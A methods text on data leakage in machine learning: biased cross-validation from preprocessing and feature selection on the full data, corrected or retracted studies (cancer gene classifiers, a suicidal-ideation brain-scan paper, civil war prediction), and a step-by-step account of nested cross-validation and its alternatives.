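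The evidence on steps that use only the features, such as rescaling or filling in missing values, appears to conflict. Moscovich and Rosset prove in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that such steps can bias cross-validation in either direction, but the 2026 benchmarks show almost no effect. The question matters because the practice is common. Moscovich and Rosset examined 20 papers with cross-validated models published in *Science* over 18 months, and seven had preprocessed the whole dataset before cross-validating.

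Their main example is selecting features by variance, which *The Elements of Statistical Learning* had treated as safe. They simulated datasets with 100 or 1,000 features, kept the eight with the highest variance across training and held-out examples together, and fitted a linear regression. Over a million runs per setting, the average error was higher on held-out examples than on new ones, so the estimate was too pessimistic. An extreme value in a held-out example raises that feature's variance, making the feature more likely to be selected. Held-out examples therefore tend to have larger values of the selected features than new examples, and these larger values magnify any error in the fitted weights. In one setting with 20 to 25 training examples, the regression did worse than always predicting zero on held-out examples but better on new data.

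Moscovich and Rosset analyze a simplified case with one selected feature and one held-out example. They show that the bias in squared error vanishes as the number of training examples $n$ grows with the number of features $p$ fixed, but approaches $p/n$, and so increases without limit, as $p$ grows with $n$ fixed. This growth reflects the scale of the outcome, whose variance in their model also equals $p$. Relative to that variance, the bias is about $1/n$, or 5% with 20 training examples.

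Their second example produces optimism. Suppose each example belongs to one of $C$ equally common categories, and an analyst merges all categories that appear only once in the whole dataset into a single group called "rare". For every other category, the prediction is the average outcome of its training examples, and for the rare group it is zero. With leave-one-out cross-validation and outcomes that depend only on the category, the difference between the held-out error and the error on new examples is

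$$-\frac{n}{C}\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{n}.$$

The difference is negative because a held-out example counts towards the size of its category. One training example from the same category is enough to keep it out of the rare group, whereas a new example needs two examples from its category in the dataset. The held-out error is about half the error on new examples when there are as many training examples as categories, and both errors are below 5% of the variance between categories when there are five times as many. In simulations with 20 categories and a higher cutoff for rarity, the bias changed sign with the amount of noise and the number of held-out examples.

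The benchmarks test much milder conditions. Sharma found that rescaling features on the whole dataset lowered the AUROC by 0.01 percentage points on average. Removing 20% of the values at random and replacing them with medians from the whole dataset lowered it by 0.11 points. Both 95% intervals included zero. In Roth's collection, rescaling, removing outliers and replacing features with a few combined ones (principal component analysis) each changed the average AUROC by 0.001 or less. Roth also cut larger datasets down to 50 rows, and rescaling then raised the AUROC by 0.005. A chain of three label-free steps lowered the AUROC by 0.007.

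These averages fit the theory, which predicts that the bias vanishes when there are many examples per feature. Roth's median dataset has about a hundred per feature. The theoretical examples also use squared error, which a few extreme values can strongly affect, whereas the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The benchmarks therefore suggest that rescaling an ordinary table before splitting does little harm, but they don't show that every label-free step is harmless when features outnumber examples.

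The Parkinson's experiment might have filled that gap, but its result is weak evidence. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis kept the 50 gene measurements with the highest variance, the AUROC was 0.502 with selection on all 59 people and 0.518 with selection inside the folds. With 1,000 measurements, the scores were 0.485 and 0.483. They report that selecting on everyone did not inflate the score. However, the logistic regression was no better than guessing under either procedure. When it was fit to the full data with 1,000 measurements, the penalty set every weight to zero. Such a model gives everyone the same score, so it could not have revealed a bias in either direction. A random forest would have been a better test, since it reached 0.844 with 1,000 measurements chosen by variance inside the folds.

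Label-free steps are more likely to matter when the data come from several sources. Brain scanners differ, so researchers often adjust the scans from each site to a common scale. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, trained classifiers for autism on 871 people from 17 sites, holding out one whole site at a time. Using the held-out site's unlabelled scans to set its adjustment raised the AUROC by 0.031 for a random forest and by 0.020 for a support vector machine, though the second increase could be due to chance. It did not improve the AUROC of a graph neural network. Rosenblatt and colleagues had found that adjusting for site on all the data changed the correlation by at most 0.01, perhaps because their folds did not hold out whole sites.

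Ubaida and colleagues point out that their comparison probably exaggerates the value of the extra information, because the stricter version left the held-out site's scans unadjusted. The right estimate depends on how a clinic would use the classifier. A clinic that can collect a batch of scans from its own scanner beforehand could make the adjustment and expect something like the higher score. The lower score applies if the classifier has to work from the first patient on an unfamiliar scanner.

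## Published results that were corrected or withdrawn

The researchers behind those comparisons leaked data on purpose to measure the effect. Other researchers have found accidental leaks in published papers. Some of the findings still held after correction, though with a higher error, while others did not.

### Cancer classifiers with two or three genes

Around 2001, several groups reported that a few genes could classify cancer samples almost without error. Much of the evidence came from two public datasets. One measures 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples (40 tumour and 22 normal). The other measures 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia samples (47 of one type and 25 of another).

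Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reviewed results from two groups that had chosen genes using all their samples. Xiong and colleagues had reported accuracies of 90% or more from two or three genes. Guyon and colleagues had found two genes that classified every leukaemia sample correctly in leave-one-out cross-validation. After choosing the genes, Xiong's group split the samples into training and test sets and averaged the test error over 200 random splits, but this could not remove the selection bias because every test sample had already been used to choose the genes.

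Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the analysis with the same classifier as Xiong's group, Fisher's linear discriminant, which weights the features to separate the two classes as widely as possible relative to their spread. They added genes one at a time, guided by the leave-one-out error. With three genes, the error from that search was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data, the same figures that Xiong's group had published. They then repeated the whole search inside each training part of a ten-fold cross-validation.

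| | Colon | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Error with genes chosen on all samples | 6.5% | 0% |
| Error with genes chosen inside each training part | about 15% | about 5% |
| Error from always guessing the larger class | 35% | 35% |

On the colon data, the correction raised the number of mistakes from four to about nine. Guessing would produce 22, so the genes still carry information about the tissue. The two error rates also come from rules with different numbers of genes, since the 6.5% is for a rule with three genes and the 15% is for rules with eight or more. The corrected errors may be slightly too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan first cut each dataset to 400 genes using all the samples. They did this to save computing time and ignored the resulting bias because they expected it to be small.

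They obtained similar errors with the bootstrap. This method draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that about 63.2% of the samples appear at least once. The analyst selects genes and trains on the drawn samples, then scores the classifier on the others. The average error over many draws, $B_1$, tends to be too high because each classifier sees fewer distinct samples. The ".632+" estimate therefore mixes it with the training error $AE$:

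$$B_{.632+} = (1-w)\,AE + w\,B_1, \qquad w = \frac{0.632}{1 - 0.368\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{B_1 - AE}{\gamma - AE}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the expected error if features and labels were unrelated. For a classifier that has only memorised its training data, $B_1$ equals $\gamma$, so $r$ and $w$ are both 1 and the misleading training error does not affect the estimate.

Cross-validation and the bootstrap both reuse the data, so Ambroise and McLachlan also compared cross-validation with a test on untouched samples. They split the colon data into two halves of 31 samples, each with 20 tumours and 11 normal tissues. They used one half to select genes, train a support vector machine and run cross-validation, and the other half only to test the classifier. They selected genes with the method of Guyon's group, which repeatedly discards the genes with the smallest weights.

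Over 50 random divisions, the average error on the untouched half was lowest with 26 genes, at 17.5%. Ten-fold cross-validation with selection inside the folds came close to those test errors. The leave-one-out error from the gene search was far too low. Repeating the exercise with all 62 samples gave an estimated bias of 10 to 15 percentage points.

On the leukaemia data, the bias was about five percentage points in the split-sample check and two to three points with all 72 samples. Ambroise and McLachlan attribute the difference from the colon data to the leukaemia types being easier to tell apart. The previous section's formula for combining real signal with chance gaps makes this plausible. With chance gaps worth 2.2 standard deviations, a true error of 15% would be estimated as 6.5%, as on the colon data, while a true error of 5% would be estimated as about 2.4%.

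A few ambiguous samples can account for much of the bias. Six of the colon samples had doubtful labels, and the estimated bias fell almost to zero when Ambroise and McLachlan removed them. They point out that this is unsurprising, because any classifier will look nearly perfect on a dataset without its difficult cases.

They also shuffled the colon labels at random 20 times and reran the support vector machine. When genes were chosen using all samples, the leave-one-out error averaged close to zero for 128 genes and about 10% for eight. When genes were chosen inside the folds, it was between 40% and 45%. *Entropy-based gene ranking without selection bias* reports that the leaky procedure gave similar error estimates for real and randomised colon labels. A near-zero error from that procedure was therefore almost no evidence that the genes could identify a tumour.

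Feature selection leakage continued after the correction. In 2006, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* described the resulting bias as well known but cited nine publications whose results still contained it.

### Brain scans and suicidal ideation

In October 2017, Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University and six colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that brain scans could identify young adults who were thinking about suicide. In the scanner, participants thought about 30 words, including "death" and "praise", each shown six times. The team recruited 79 people but based its main analysis on 34, 17 with suicidal thoughts and 17 healthy controls. It left out most of the others because their scans were too noisy to show which word they were thinking about.

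The analysis had four steps:

1. Find the small blocks of brain tissue that responded consistently each time the same word appeared, leaving out the participant to be tested.
2. Group these blocks into regions, about 25 in all.
3. Search for the words and regions that best distinguished the two groups. The search kept six words and five regions.
4. Train a classifier on 33 participants, using the activity of the five regions for the six words, and predict the group of the remaining participant.

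Leave-one-out cross-validation gave 31 correct predictions out of 34, an accuracy of 91%.

The leak was in the third step, the search for features. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, concluded that this search had used all 34 participants and their group labels, so each participant's data had helped determine the features later used to classify that participant. They had to infer this because Just's team had not shared the code for the search. Their main argument was that Just's team had used a single set of words and brain regions for everyone, and they could see no way to choose that set without data from every participant.

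There are about 32 billion ways to choose six of 30 words and five of 25 regions. A stepwise search tries only a tiny fraction of them, but Just's team used classification accuracy to guide the search, so each step favoured combinations that happened to suit these 34 people.

Neither of the two further tests in the 2017 paper fixed the problem. In the first, the team trained on nine people from each group and tested on the other eight, repeating this 1,000 times, and accuracy averaged 76%. The words and regions appear to have stayed the same, in which case the team had still used data from the test participants to choose them.

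The second test used 21 people with suicidal thoughts whose scans had been too noisy for the main analysis. The classifier identified 17 of them, and the reported accuracy was 87%. But the comparison group was the same 17 controls already used for feature selection and training. A classifier that only reacted to noise in the scans could have produced this result. Testing the 24 controls left out of the main analysis could have revealed this fault, but the team did not include them.

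Verstynen and Kording ran the original classifier again with different sets of features:

| Words | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Published six | Published five | 91% |
| Published six | All | 65% |
| All 30 | Published five | 59% |
| All 30 | All | 41% |
| Chosen by their own stepwise search | Chosen by their own stepwise search | 32% |

The accuracy of 41%, or 14 correct out of 34, is within the range expected from guessing. This is the only row without the leak, because it skips the search. But the drop from 91% to 41% overstates how much the leak inflated the accuracy. Using every word and region gives the classifier about 750 numbers per person instead of 30, and useless features can themselves lower its accuracy on new people.

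Repeating the search for words and regions inside each cross-validation round would have measured the bias more directly, but Verstynen and Kording thought the sample was too small for unbiased selection. Each round would probably have selected different words and regions. That would not invalidate the estimate, because cross-validation evaluates the learning procedure rather than one list of features. Ambroise and McLachlan also expected the selected genes to change between rounds.

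The 32% score from Verstynen and Kording's own search is harder to interpret. Their search also used all 34 participants, so its score should have been optimistic too. The score may have been low because they selected features with a logistic regression but scored them with the original classifier. The result shows that a standard search failed to recover the published features, but it doesn't show how large the leak was.

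Simon Eickhoff of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and three colleagues had published a separate critique in 2021. They shuffled the group labels 800 times and found that, with such a small sample, the accuracy was uncertain by about 20 percentage points. They also varied six of the study's settings one at a time, such as the minimum size of a region and whether to exclude the back of the brain. The published choice gave the best accuracy for all six, and small changes often lowered it substantially. This would be unlikely if the settings had been chosen without regard to the result, so the search for words and regions may not have been the only reason the reported accuracy was too high.

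Verstynen and Kording submitted a critique of the paper by Just and his colleagues in 2020. Just and his colleagues found the flaw while revising their reply, and retracted the paper on 6 April 2023. Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* reproduces the retraction notice, in which they wrote that "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". The notice is the strongest evidence about the missing code because it comes from the people who wrote that code. By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the study 134 times.

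A new sample of participants might have exposed the problem before publication. According to Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place*, a reviewer had asked for one, and the journal's chief editor rejected the manuscript in July 2017 because it lacked one. The journal published the paper three months later without new participants. The study helped Just and a co-author win a $3.8 million grant for a larger follow-up. After the retraction, Just maintained that the main effect was real, though weaker than reported.

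Just, Mason and colleagues have since published results from a larger sample in *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (2026). The new analysis concentrated on brain regions that earlier research had linked to thinking about oneself. Dolan, in *How "mindreading" AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (2026), reports that the classifier distinguished 89 people with suicidal thoughts from 65 controls with 57% to 61% accuracy. Always guessing the larger group would be right 58% of the time, so these figures show a real effect only if they were calculated with both groups weighted equally.

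The follow-up also casts doubt on the features chosen in 2017. Only the words related to suicide distinguished the groups, while positive and negative words did no better than chance. Five of the six words the earlier search selected were positive or negative, such as "good" and "trouble". The two studies used somewhat different word lists, but we would expect this result if the earlier search had mostly picked up chance differences.

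### Civil war prediction

Civil wars begin rarely, so predicting them is similar to predicting rare failures. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that predict civil war from features such as national income and poverty rates. They found 12 that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the only ones that reported a large advantage for complex models, such as random forests, over logistic regression.

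The main leak came from how Muchlinski and colleagues handled missing values. They filled in the training and test data together, and because 95% of the values in the out-of-sample data were missing, the test data consisted mostly of values produced by this faulty procedure. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, reused the filled-in dataset, so the same mistake affected three papers.

In Sharma's benchmark, filling in missing values with medians from the whole dataset did almost no harm, but only 20% of the values were missing and the medians were calculated without using the labels. A method that uses the outcome to fill in missing values can leak information about a test case's label into its features. The large effect in the civil war papers would be easier to explain if such a leak occurred.

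| Paper | Leak | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Missing values filled in on training and test data together | Random forests no better than logistic regression |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused the filled-in data | Random forests no better than logistic regression |
| Wang | Reused the filled-in data; trained on later years to predict earlier ones | AUROC advantage over logistic regression falls from 0.14 to 0.01 |
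| Kaufman and colleagues | Features that stand in for the outcome; trained on later years to predict earlier ones | No model better than repeating the previous year's outcome |

The leaks also raised the scores of logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the complex models gained more because they fit spurious patterns more easily. A comparison between two models can therefore be wrong even when both are given the same leaky data.

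Removing the leaks doesn't solve the problem of having few positives. Kapoor and Narayanan found no leak in a paper by Blair and Sambanis, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war, about the same as the number of failures in the operator's log. The reported AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's advantage over four simpler ones could have been due to chance. Nine of the 12 papers reported no measure of uncertainty for such comparisons.

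### How common the error is

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. In their 2023 article, they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest version of their list, from May 2024, is on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. It contains 41 reviews from 30 fields that together found errors in 648 papers.

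Feature selection leakage accounts for a minority of the 648 affected papers. Nine of the 41 reviews mention feature selection on training and test data together, and these nine cover 159 affected papers. Three of them, covering 72 papers, list no other fault. The other six list several faults without saying how many papers had each one. If each of the six found at least one paper with leaky feature selection, the total is between 78 and 159 papers, or 12% to 25% of the 648. The remaining papers had other faults, such as having no test set or placing related examples in both training and test data.

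Some reviews also give the number of papers they examined. Among the reviews that list only leaky feature selection, one in clinical epidemiology found errors in 48 of 71 papers, and one in genomics found them in 23 of 41. Across all kinds of leakage, the share of faulty papers ranges from 15% in a neuroimaging review to 100% in two others. A few large reviews account for much of the total of 648 papers. One, on predicting court decisions and other legal questions, contributed 156, none of them listed for feature selection.

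These counts don't measure how common leakage is in research as a whole. The list includes only reviews that found errors, and researchers are more likely to audit fields where they already suspect problems. Both would make the share of faulty papers higher in the list than in research generally. But nobody has audited most papers, so the total number of faulty ones is almost certainly higher than 648. Kapoor and Narayanan call their survey a lower bound.

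The survey also doesn't show how much each error mattered. It counts a paper whose error rate would rise slightly after correction the same as one whose main finding would disappear. Most of the reviews were based only on the text of the papers, where a leak may leave no trace. According to Princeton University, nobody could have found the errors in the civil war papers by reading them. Kapoor and Narayanan found them because they searched only papers with complete code and data. A leak in unshared code is likely to go uncounted.

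## Putting feature selection inside cross-validation, and when to nest

To correct full-data selection, an analyst moves the selection step from before the split to inside the loop. For the log with ten failures, the operator would proceed as follows:

1. List every step that uses the labels, from the first filter to the alarm threshold, and write down the rule for each.
2. Split the runs into folds.
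3. In each round, carry out all the listed steps from scratch, using only the training part.
4. Score the held-out fold once with the resulting classifier, and change nothing in response.
5. After the last round, calculate the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the AUROC from the held-out scores.
6. Run all the listed steps again on the whole log to build the classifier that goes into service.

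In the two scripts below, `X` holds the features, `y` the labels and `s` the held-out scores. The function `top20` returns the 20 features most correlated with the labels.

```
FAULTY                                  CORRECT

best = top20(X, y)
for train, test in folds:               for train, test in folds:

best = top20(X[train], y[train])
    model = fit(X[train, best],             model = fit(X[train, best],
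                y[train])                               y[train])
    s[test] = model(X[test, best])          s[test] = model(X[test, best])
report(s, y)                            report(s, y)

best = top20(X, y)
final = fit(X[:, best], y)              final = fit(X[:, best], y)
```

The two scripts' outputs differ only in the reported score. The deployed classifier is the same, because both scripts end by choosing 20 features and fitting the weights on all 1,000 runs.

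The list in step 1 is easy to leave incomplete, especially when someone else has already filtered the data. Zhu, McLachlan and colleagues (2008), in *On selection biases with prediction rules formed from gene expression data*, studied tumours from 78 breast cancer patients, 34 of whom developed metastases within five years. An earlier team had already used these patients to pick the 70 genes most correlated with the outcome. When Zhu and colleagues started from those 70 genes and narrowed them to 32 inside each fold, the error was 19%. When they also reselected the 70 inside each fold, starting from 5,422 genes, the error was 35%. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, add that nobody can correct this bias if only the 70 selected genes are available.

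Decisions made by eye also belong on the list. An operator who plots the features with failures and negatives in different colours, then drops those that look uninformative, is doing feature selection. This is also hard to repeat five times without remembering the earlier rounds. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, advise analysts to define in advance how they will make each decision, even when the decision depends on the data. Label-free steps such as rescaling can go inside the loop as well, since repeating them takes almost no extra computing time.

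### Fixed rules and compared scores

The corrected script is enough for a fixed rule such as "keep the 20 best features", but not if the operator runs it with 5, 20 and 100 features and reports the best of the three scores. Each score is sound by itself, but picking the best one uses the held-out failures to choose the number of features. The same problem arises when the operator chooses a penalty or a type of classifier by comparing cross-validation scores. Getting an unbiased score for the winner requires either nested cross-validation or a test set that was not used in the comparison.

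A number that is fixed in the final script may have been tuned earlier. For example, the operator may have tried several feature-list lengths and chosen 20 because it scored best.

The breast cancer data show the two biases separately. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly discarded the genes with the smallest weights in a support vector machine, which gave 14 candidate list lengths, from one gene to all 5,422.

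| How they estimated the error with ten-fold cross-validation | Error | Mistakes in 78 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Eight genes chosen on all patients | 15% | about 12 |
| Eight genes chosen afresh in each fold | 29% | about 23 |
| Genes and list length both chosen afresh in each fold | 37% | about 29 |
| Always guessing the larger class | 44% | 34 |

Selecting genes inside each fold corrected the larger bias, but the 29% error estimate was still too low. It was the lowest of the 14 estimates, and the lists of eight and 256 genes both produced it. The neighbouring lists of four and 16 genes had errors of 42% and 38%, so the low error at eight genes was probably due to chance. With 78 patients, an error rate near 35% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the lowest of 14 such estimates can easily be one standard error too low.

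The correction for list length was smaller on other data:

| Task | Samples | Lowest error, selection inside folds | Error with list length also chosen inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer outcome | 78 | 29% | 37% |
| Breast cancer outcome, larger study | 240 | 26% | 28% |
| Breast cancer or normal | 102 | 15.6% | 18% |
| Colon tumour or normal | 62 | 10.8% | 12% |

The figures for 240 patients come from McLachlan and colleagues, and the others come from Zhu and colleagues. On the colon data, the difference is less than one mistake. Each estimate appears to come from a single division into ten folds, so another division could have changed any of these differences by a few mistakes.

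### The bias from picking the best configuration

Suppose the operator tries 12 settings, made up of four list lengths with three penalties each, and all 12 are equally good. Their cross-validated errors will still differ by chance. Varma and Simon give a simple argument for why the lowest one misleads. If each estimate is as likely to fall below the true error as above it, the probability that the lowest of $K$ independent estimates falls below it is

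$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K}.$$

For 12 settings this is 99.98%.

The bias depends on how noisy the scores are. An AUROC near 0.75 estimated from ten failures has a standard error of about 0.09. The best of 12 independent scores is on average 1.63 standard errors above the truth, so the bias would be about 0.15. In practice, all 12 scores come from the same runs and tend to be too high or too low together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls to about 0.05. Trying 12 similar settings therefore produces less bias than trying 12 unrelated methods.

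A single error estimate can be much further off than the average. When Varma and Simon tuned classifiers on noise features, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low in more than a fifth of the simulated datasets.

On real data, Roth found that picking the best of ten configurations raised the AUROC by an average of 0.040. The configurations came from a pool of 19 random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees. The AUROC rose in 92% of the datasets. The increase was 0.022 with five configurations and 0.044 with all 19.

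Some of that increase is real. Roth compared the winner with a configuration picked at random, and some configurations are better than others on new data too. A separate experiment, which cut datasets down to various sizes, helps to divide the two parts:

| Rows | Increase in AUROC from picking the best |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 0.083 |
| 500 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 |

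At 10,000 rows the scores contain little noise, so most of the remaining 0.039 probably reflects real differences between configurations, as Roth also concludes. If those differences are about as large in small samples, roughly 0.08 of the 0.115 at 50 rows is optimism. This division is rough because the last row of the table comes from a smaller collection of 152 large datasets.

The main experiment also has an unexplained result. With only one configuration to choose from, both procedures pick at random and should score the same, but the leaky one scored 0.021 lower. Roth suggests that this is noise, but across 2,047 datasets the difference is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two procedures must differ in some other way. The increases reported for five or more configurations may therefore be too small.

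A noisy comparison can also lead the operator to a worse classifier. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compares two versions of a classifier that judges new examples by their similarity to training examples. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance. The flexible version has a separate setting for every feature, and a value of zero removes that feature, so tuning these settings is a form of feature selection. The flexible version can imitate the simple one, so it would never do worse if the tuning were perfect.

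They tuned both versions on 13 benchmark datasets by minimising leave-one-out error. The flexible version had the better tuning score on 11 of them but made more mistakes on test data in eight of those 11. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

In simulated data with 64 examples, the cross-validation error kept falling as tuning continued, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. Cawley and Talbot conclude that analysts should treat tuning as part of fitting and repeat it whenever they fit a model to a new sample.

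### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Nested cross-validation applies this principle by placing the whole comparison inside each training part. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 12 settings, the operator does the following:

1. Set aside outer fold 1, which leaves 800 runs with eight failures.
2. Divide the 800 runs into four inner folds.
3. For each of the 12 settings and each inner fold, select features and train on the other 600 runs, then score the 200 runs of the inner fold.
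4. Choose the setting with the best inner score.
5. With that setting, select features and train on all 800 runs, then score outer fold 1 once.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and calculate the error from the 1,000 outer scores.
7. Build the classifier for service by applying steps 2 to 5 to all 1,000 runs, without the final scoring.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{A}_\lambda$ be the learning procedure with setting $\lambda$, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}(\mathcal{A}_\lambda, D_{-k})$ be its ordinary cross-validation error on the data without outer fold $k$. Then

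$$\hat\lambda_k = \arg\min_{\lambda}\ \widehat{\mathrm{Err}}(\mathcal{A}_\lambda, D_{-k}), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\text{nested}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in I_k} L\big(y_i,\ \mathcal{A}_{\hat\lambda_k}(D_{-k})(x_i)\big).$$

Nested cross-validation is ordinary cross-validation applied to a procedure that itself contains a cross-validation. If a software function already tunes its own penalty by cross-validation, the operator can get a nested estimate by calling that function inside an ordinary cross-validation loop. Each inner fold here has only two failures, so the choice of setting will be uncertain.

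The number of fits follows from a formula given by Baygin and colleagues. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ settings, it is

$$K_o\,(K_i\,|\Lambda| + 1) = 5 \times (4 \times 12 + 1) = 245.$$

Each outer round needs 48 fits to compare the settings and one to train the winner. Building the classifier for service takes another 49 fits. If the 12 settings differ only in list length and penalty, they can all use the same feature ranking on a given training part. The outer rounds then need 25 rankings instead of 245, one for each inner training part and one for each outer training part.

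McLachlan and colleagues describe a convenient way to form the inner folds by reusing the outer ones. When fold 1 is set aside, folds 2 to 5 serve as the four inner folds. Many of the fits are then the same, because a classifier trained without folds 1 and 2 is needed both when fold 1 is the outer fold and when fold 2 is. There are ten pairs of folds, so the operator needs only 10 × 12 + 5 = 125 different fits, provided training the same setting on the same data always gives the same result.

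Varma and Simon checked the nested estimate against large independent samples. For a classifier tuned on pure noise, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, when the true error was 50%. For a support vector machine on data where ten of 6,000 features truly differed between the classes, it gave 35.3%, when the true error was 32.0%. The nested estimates were three or four percentage points too high, whereas on noise, the error estimates from the cross-validation used for tuning were eight to 12 points too low.

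They attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That cannot explain the result for pure noise, where more training data would not help. Leaving out one sample at a time in the outer loop is a likelier cause. Each class had 20 samples, so the training set always held 19 from the held-out sample's class and 20 from the other, which can bias a classifier slightly towards the wrong class. Stratified folds avoid this by keeping the class proportions equal.

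### When the folds choose different features

The five outer rounds may choose different features and settings. As with any cross-validation, the score describes the procedure rather than any one list of features, so the operator doesn't have to choose among the lists.

How much the lists can vary is clear from the breast cancer study. Zhu and colleagues recorded which eight genes each of the ten folds chose, starting from 5,422:

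| Number of folds that chose the gene | Number of genes |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 31 |

The ten lists contained 42 different genes, and no gene appeared in all of them. One of the eight genes chosen on the full dataset was not in any fold's list, and a gene chosen in six folds was missing from the full-data list. Lists from separate groups of patients would probably overlap even less, because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their patients.

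Keeping only the features that most folds select and then running cross-validation with them is full-data selection again, because the folds together have used every label. An operator who wants to select by majority vote has to hold the vote inside each outer training part, so that the held-out fold has no influence on it. One way is to resample the 800 training runs, rank the features in each resample, and keep those chosen most often.

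Frequencies like those in the table don't affect the error estimate, but they are still worth reporting next to the final list so that readers don't assume the eight chosen genes are the only ones that matter. Several features may carry much the same information, and then the choice among them is nearly arbitrary and makes little difference to the error.

### The case against nesting

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that nesting usually wastes computing time for someone who only wants to pick a good classifier. This is compatible with Cawley's 2010 paper on the dangers of tuning, because Wainer and Cawley accept that the best score from ordinary ("flat") cross-validation is too high. They argue that if every candidate's score is too high by about the same amount, the error does not change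 which one ranks first. Nesting also does not change the final settings, since the analyst finds them by tuning on all the data in either case.

They tested this on 115 real two-class datasets and 12 types of classifier. Six times per dataset, they split the examples into halves, used one half to choose a classifier by flat and by nested cross-validation, and measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half.

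| Candidates | Same choice by both methods | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| The three best types of classifier | 71% | 33% |
| All 12 types | 62% | 8% |

On the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 examples, agreement rose to 80% and 71%. Where the choices differed, Wainer and Cawley called the flat choice's loss of accuracy irrelevant if it was smaller than the error of the nested estimate, which is the gap between the predicted accuracy and the accuracy on the other half. The difference in accuracy between the two choices was on average 0.4 percentage points below that threshold.

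This threshold is lenient in small datasets, where the nested estimate is often far off, so a sizeable loss would count as irrelevant. Even so, when Wainer and Cawley skipped the comparison and used a random forest every time, the average difference in accuracy exceeded the threshold by 1.1 points. Comparing classifiers was therefore worthwhile, and flat cross-validation was good enough for the comparison.

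Their result applies to part of the operator's problem. Suppose the operator compares three list lengths and a few penalties, selecting features inside every fold. That is a small number of settings, similar to the one to three that each of their classifiers had, so flat cross-validation will probably pick about as good a combination as nested cross-validation would. The operator can skip nesting to save computing time, as long as nobody reports the winning score as the expected error.

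The argument is weaker when the candidates differ in how much freedom they have to fit noise. Gradient boosting, which had three settings, ranked first among the 12 classifier types by flat scores but third by nested scores. Wainer and Cawley suspect that its extra setting helped it overfit the comparison. They warn researchers not to use flat scores as evidence that one method is better than another. They also exclude classifiers with very many settings, such as the flexible classifier from the 2010 paper. A search through subsets of 4,096 features, guided by cross-validation scores, has far more freedom than a fixed ranking, so a flat comparison between the two would favour the search.

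The study also included no text classification datasets, which have many, mostly empty features, and it measured accuracy, which barely reflects performance on rare failures. It therefore provides no direct evidence about a log with ten failures and thousands of features.

None of this affects the reported error. An operator who compares settings and then has to state a detection rate needs to estimate that rate on data held out from the comparison.

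### Alternatives to nesting

Nested cross-validation is one way to get such a score. The table compares it with three other ways for the log with 12 settings. The fits it lists do not include those for the final classifier.

| Method | Fits | Failures scored |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation, five outer and four inner folds | 245 | 10 |
| Untouched test set of 200 runs, four-fold tuning on the rest | 49 | 2 |
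| .632+ bootstrap with 100 draws, four-fold tuning in each | 4,900 | 10 |
| Bootstrap correction of five-fold cross-validation scores | 60 | 10 |

**An untouched test set** is the simplest method and the easiest for outsiders to check. It evaluates one classifier rather than the procedure that produced it. Baygin and colleagues note that nesting may add little when the model was fully specified in advance and the test set is large. With only two failures in the test set, however, the detection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the operator later retrains on all 1,000 runs to make use of those two failures, no unused runs remain to test the retrained classifier.

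The test set also must not be used to make any choice about the classifier. Zhu and colleagues simulated an analyst who trains a separate rule on each feature and keeps the rule with the fewest mistakes on the test set. Every feature separated the classes equally well, so no rule could have a true error below 31%. The selected rule's test error averaged 10% with 50 features and 4% with 500. Correcting for the selection raised these estimates to 32% and 30%.

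The **.632+ bootstrap**, which Ambroise and McLachlan used on the cancer data, requires fresh feature selection in every draw. Varma and Simon note that bootstrap estimates vary less than cross-validation estimates, which reduces the bias from picking the lowest one, but they can have a large bias in either direction. Each draw contains copies of some runs, so if settings are tuned inside a draw, copies of one failure can fall into both the training and the scoring part of an inner fold. The comparison then favours settings that memorise. Keeping all copies of a run in the same inner fold prevents this.

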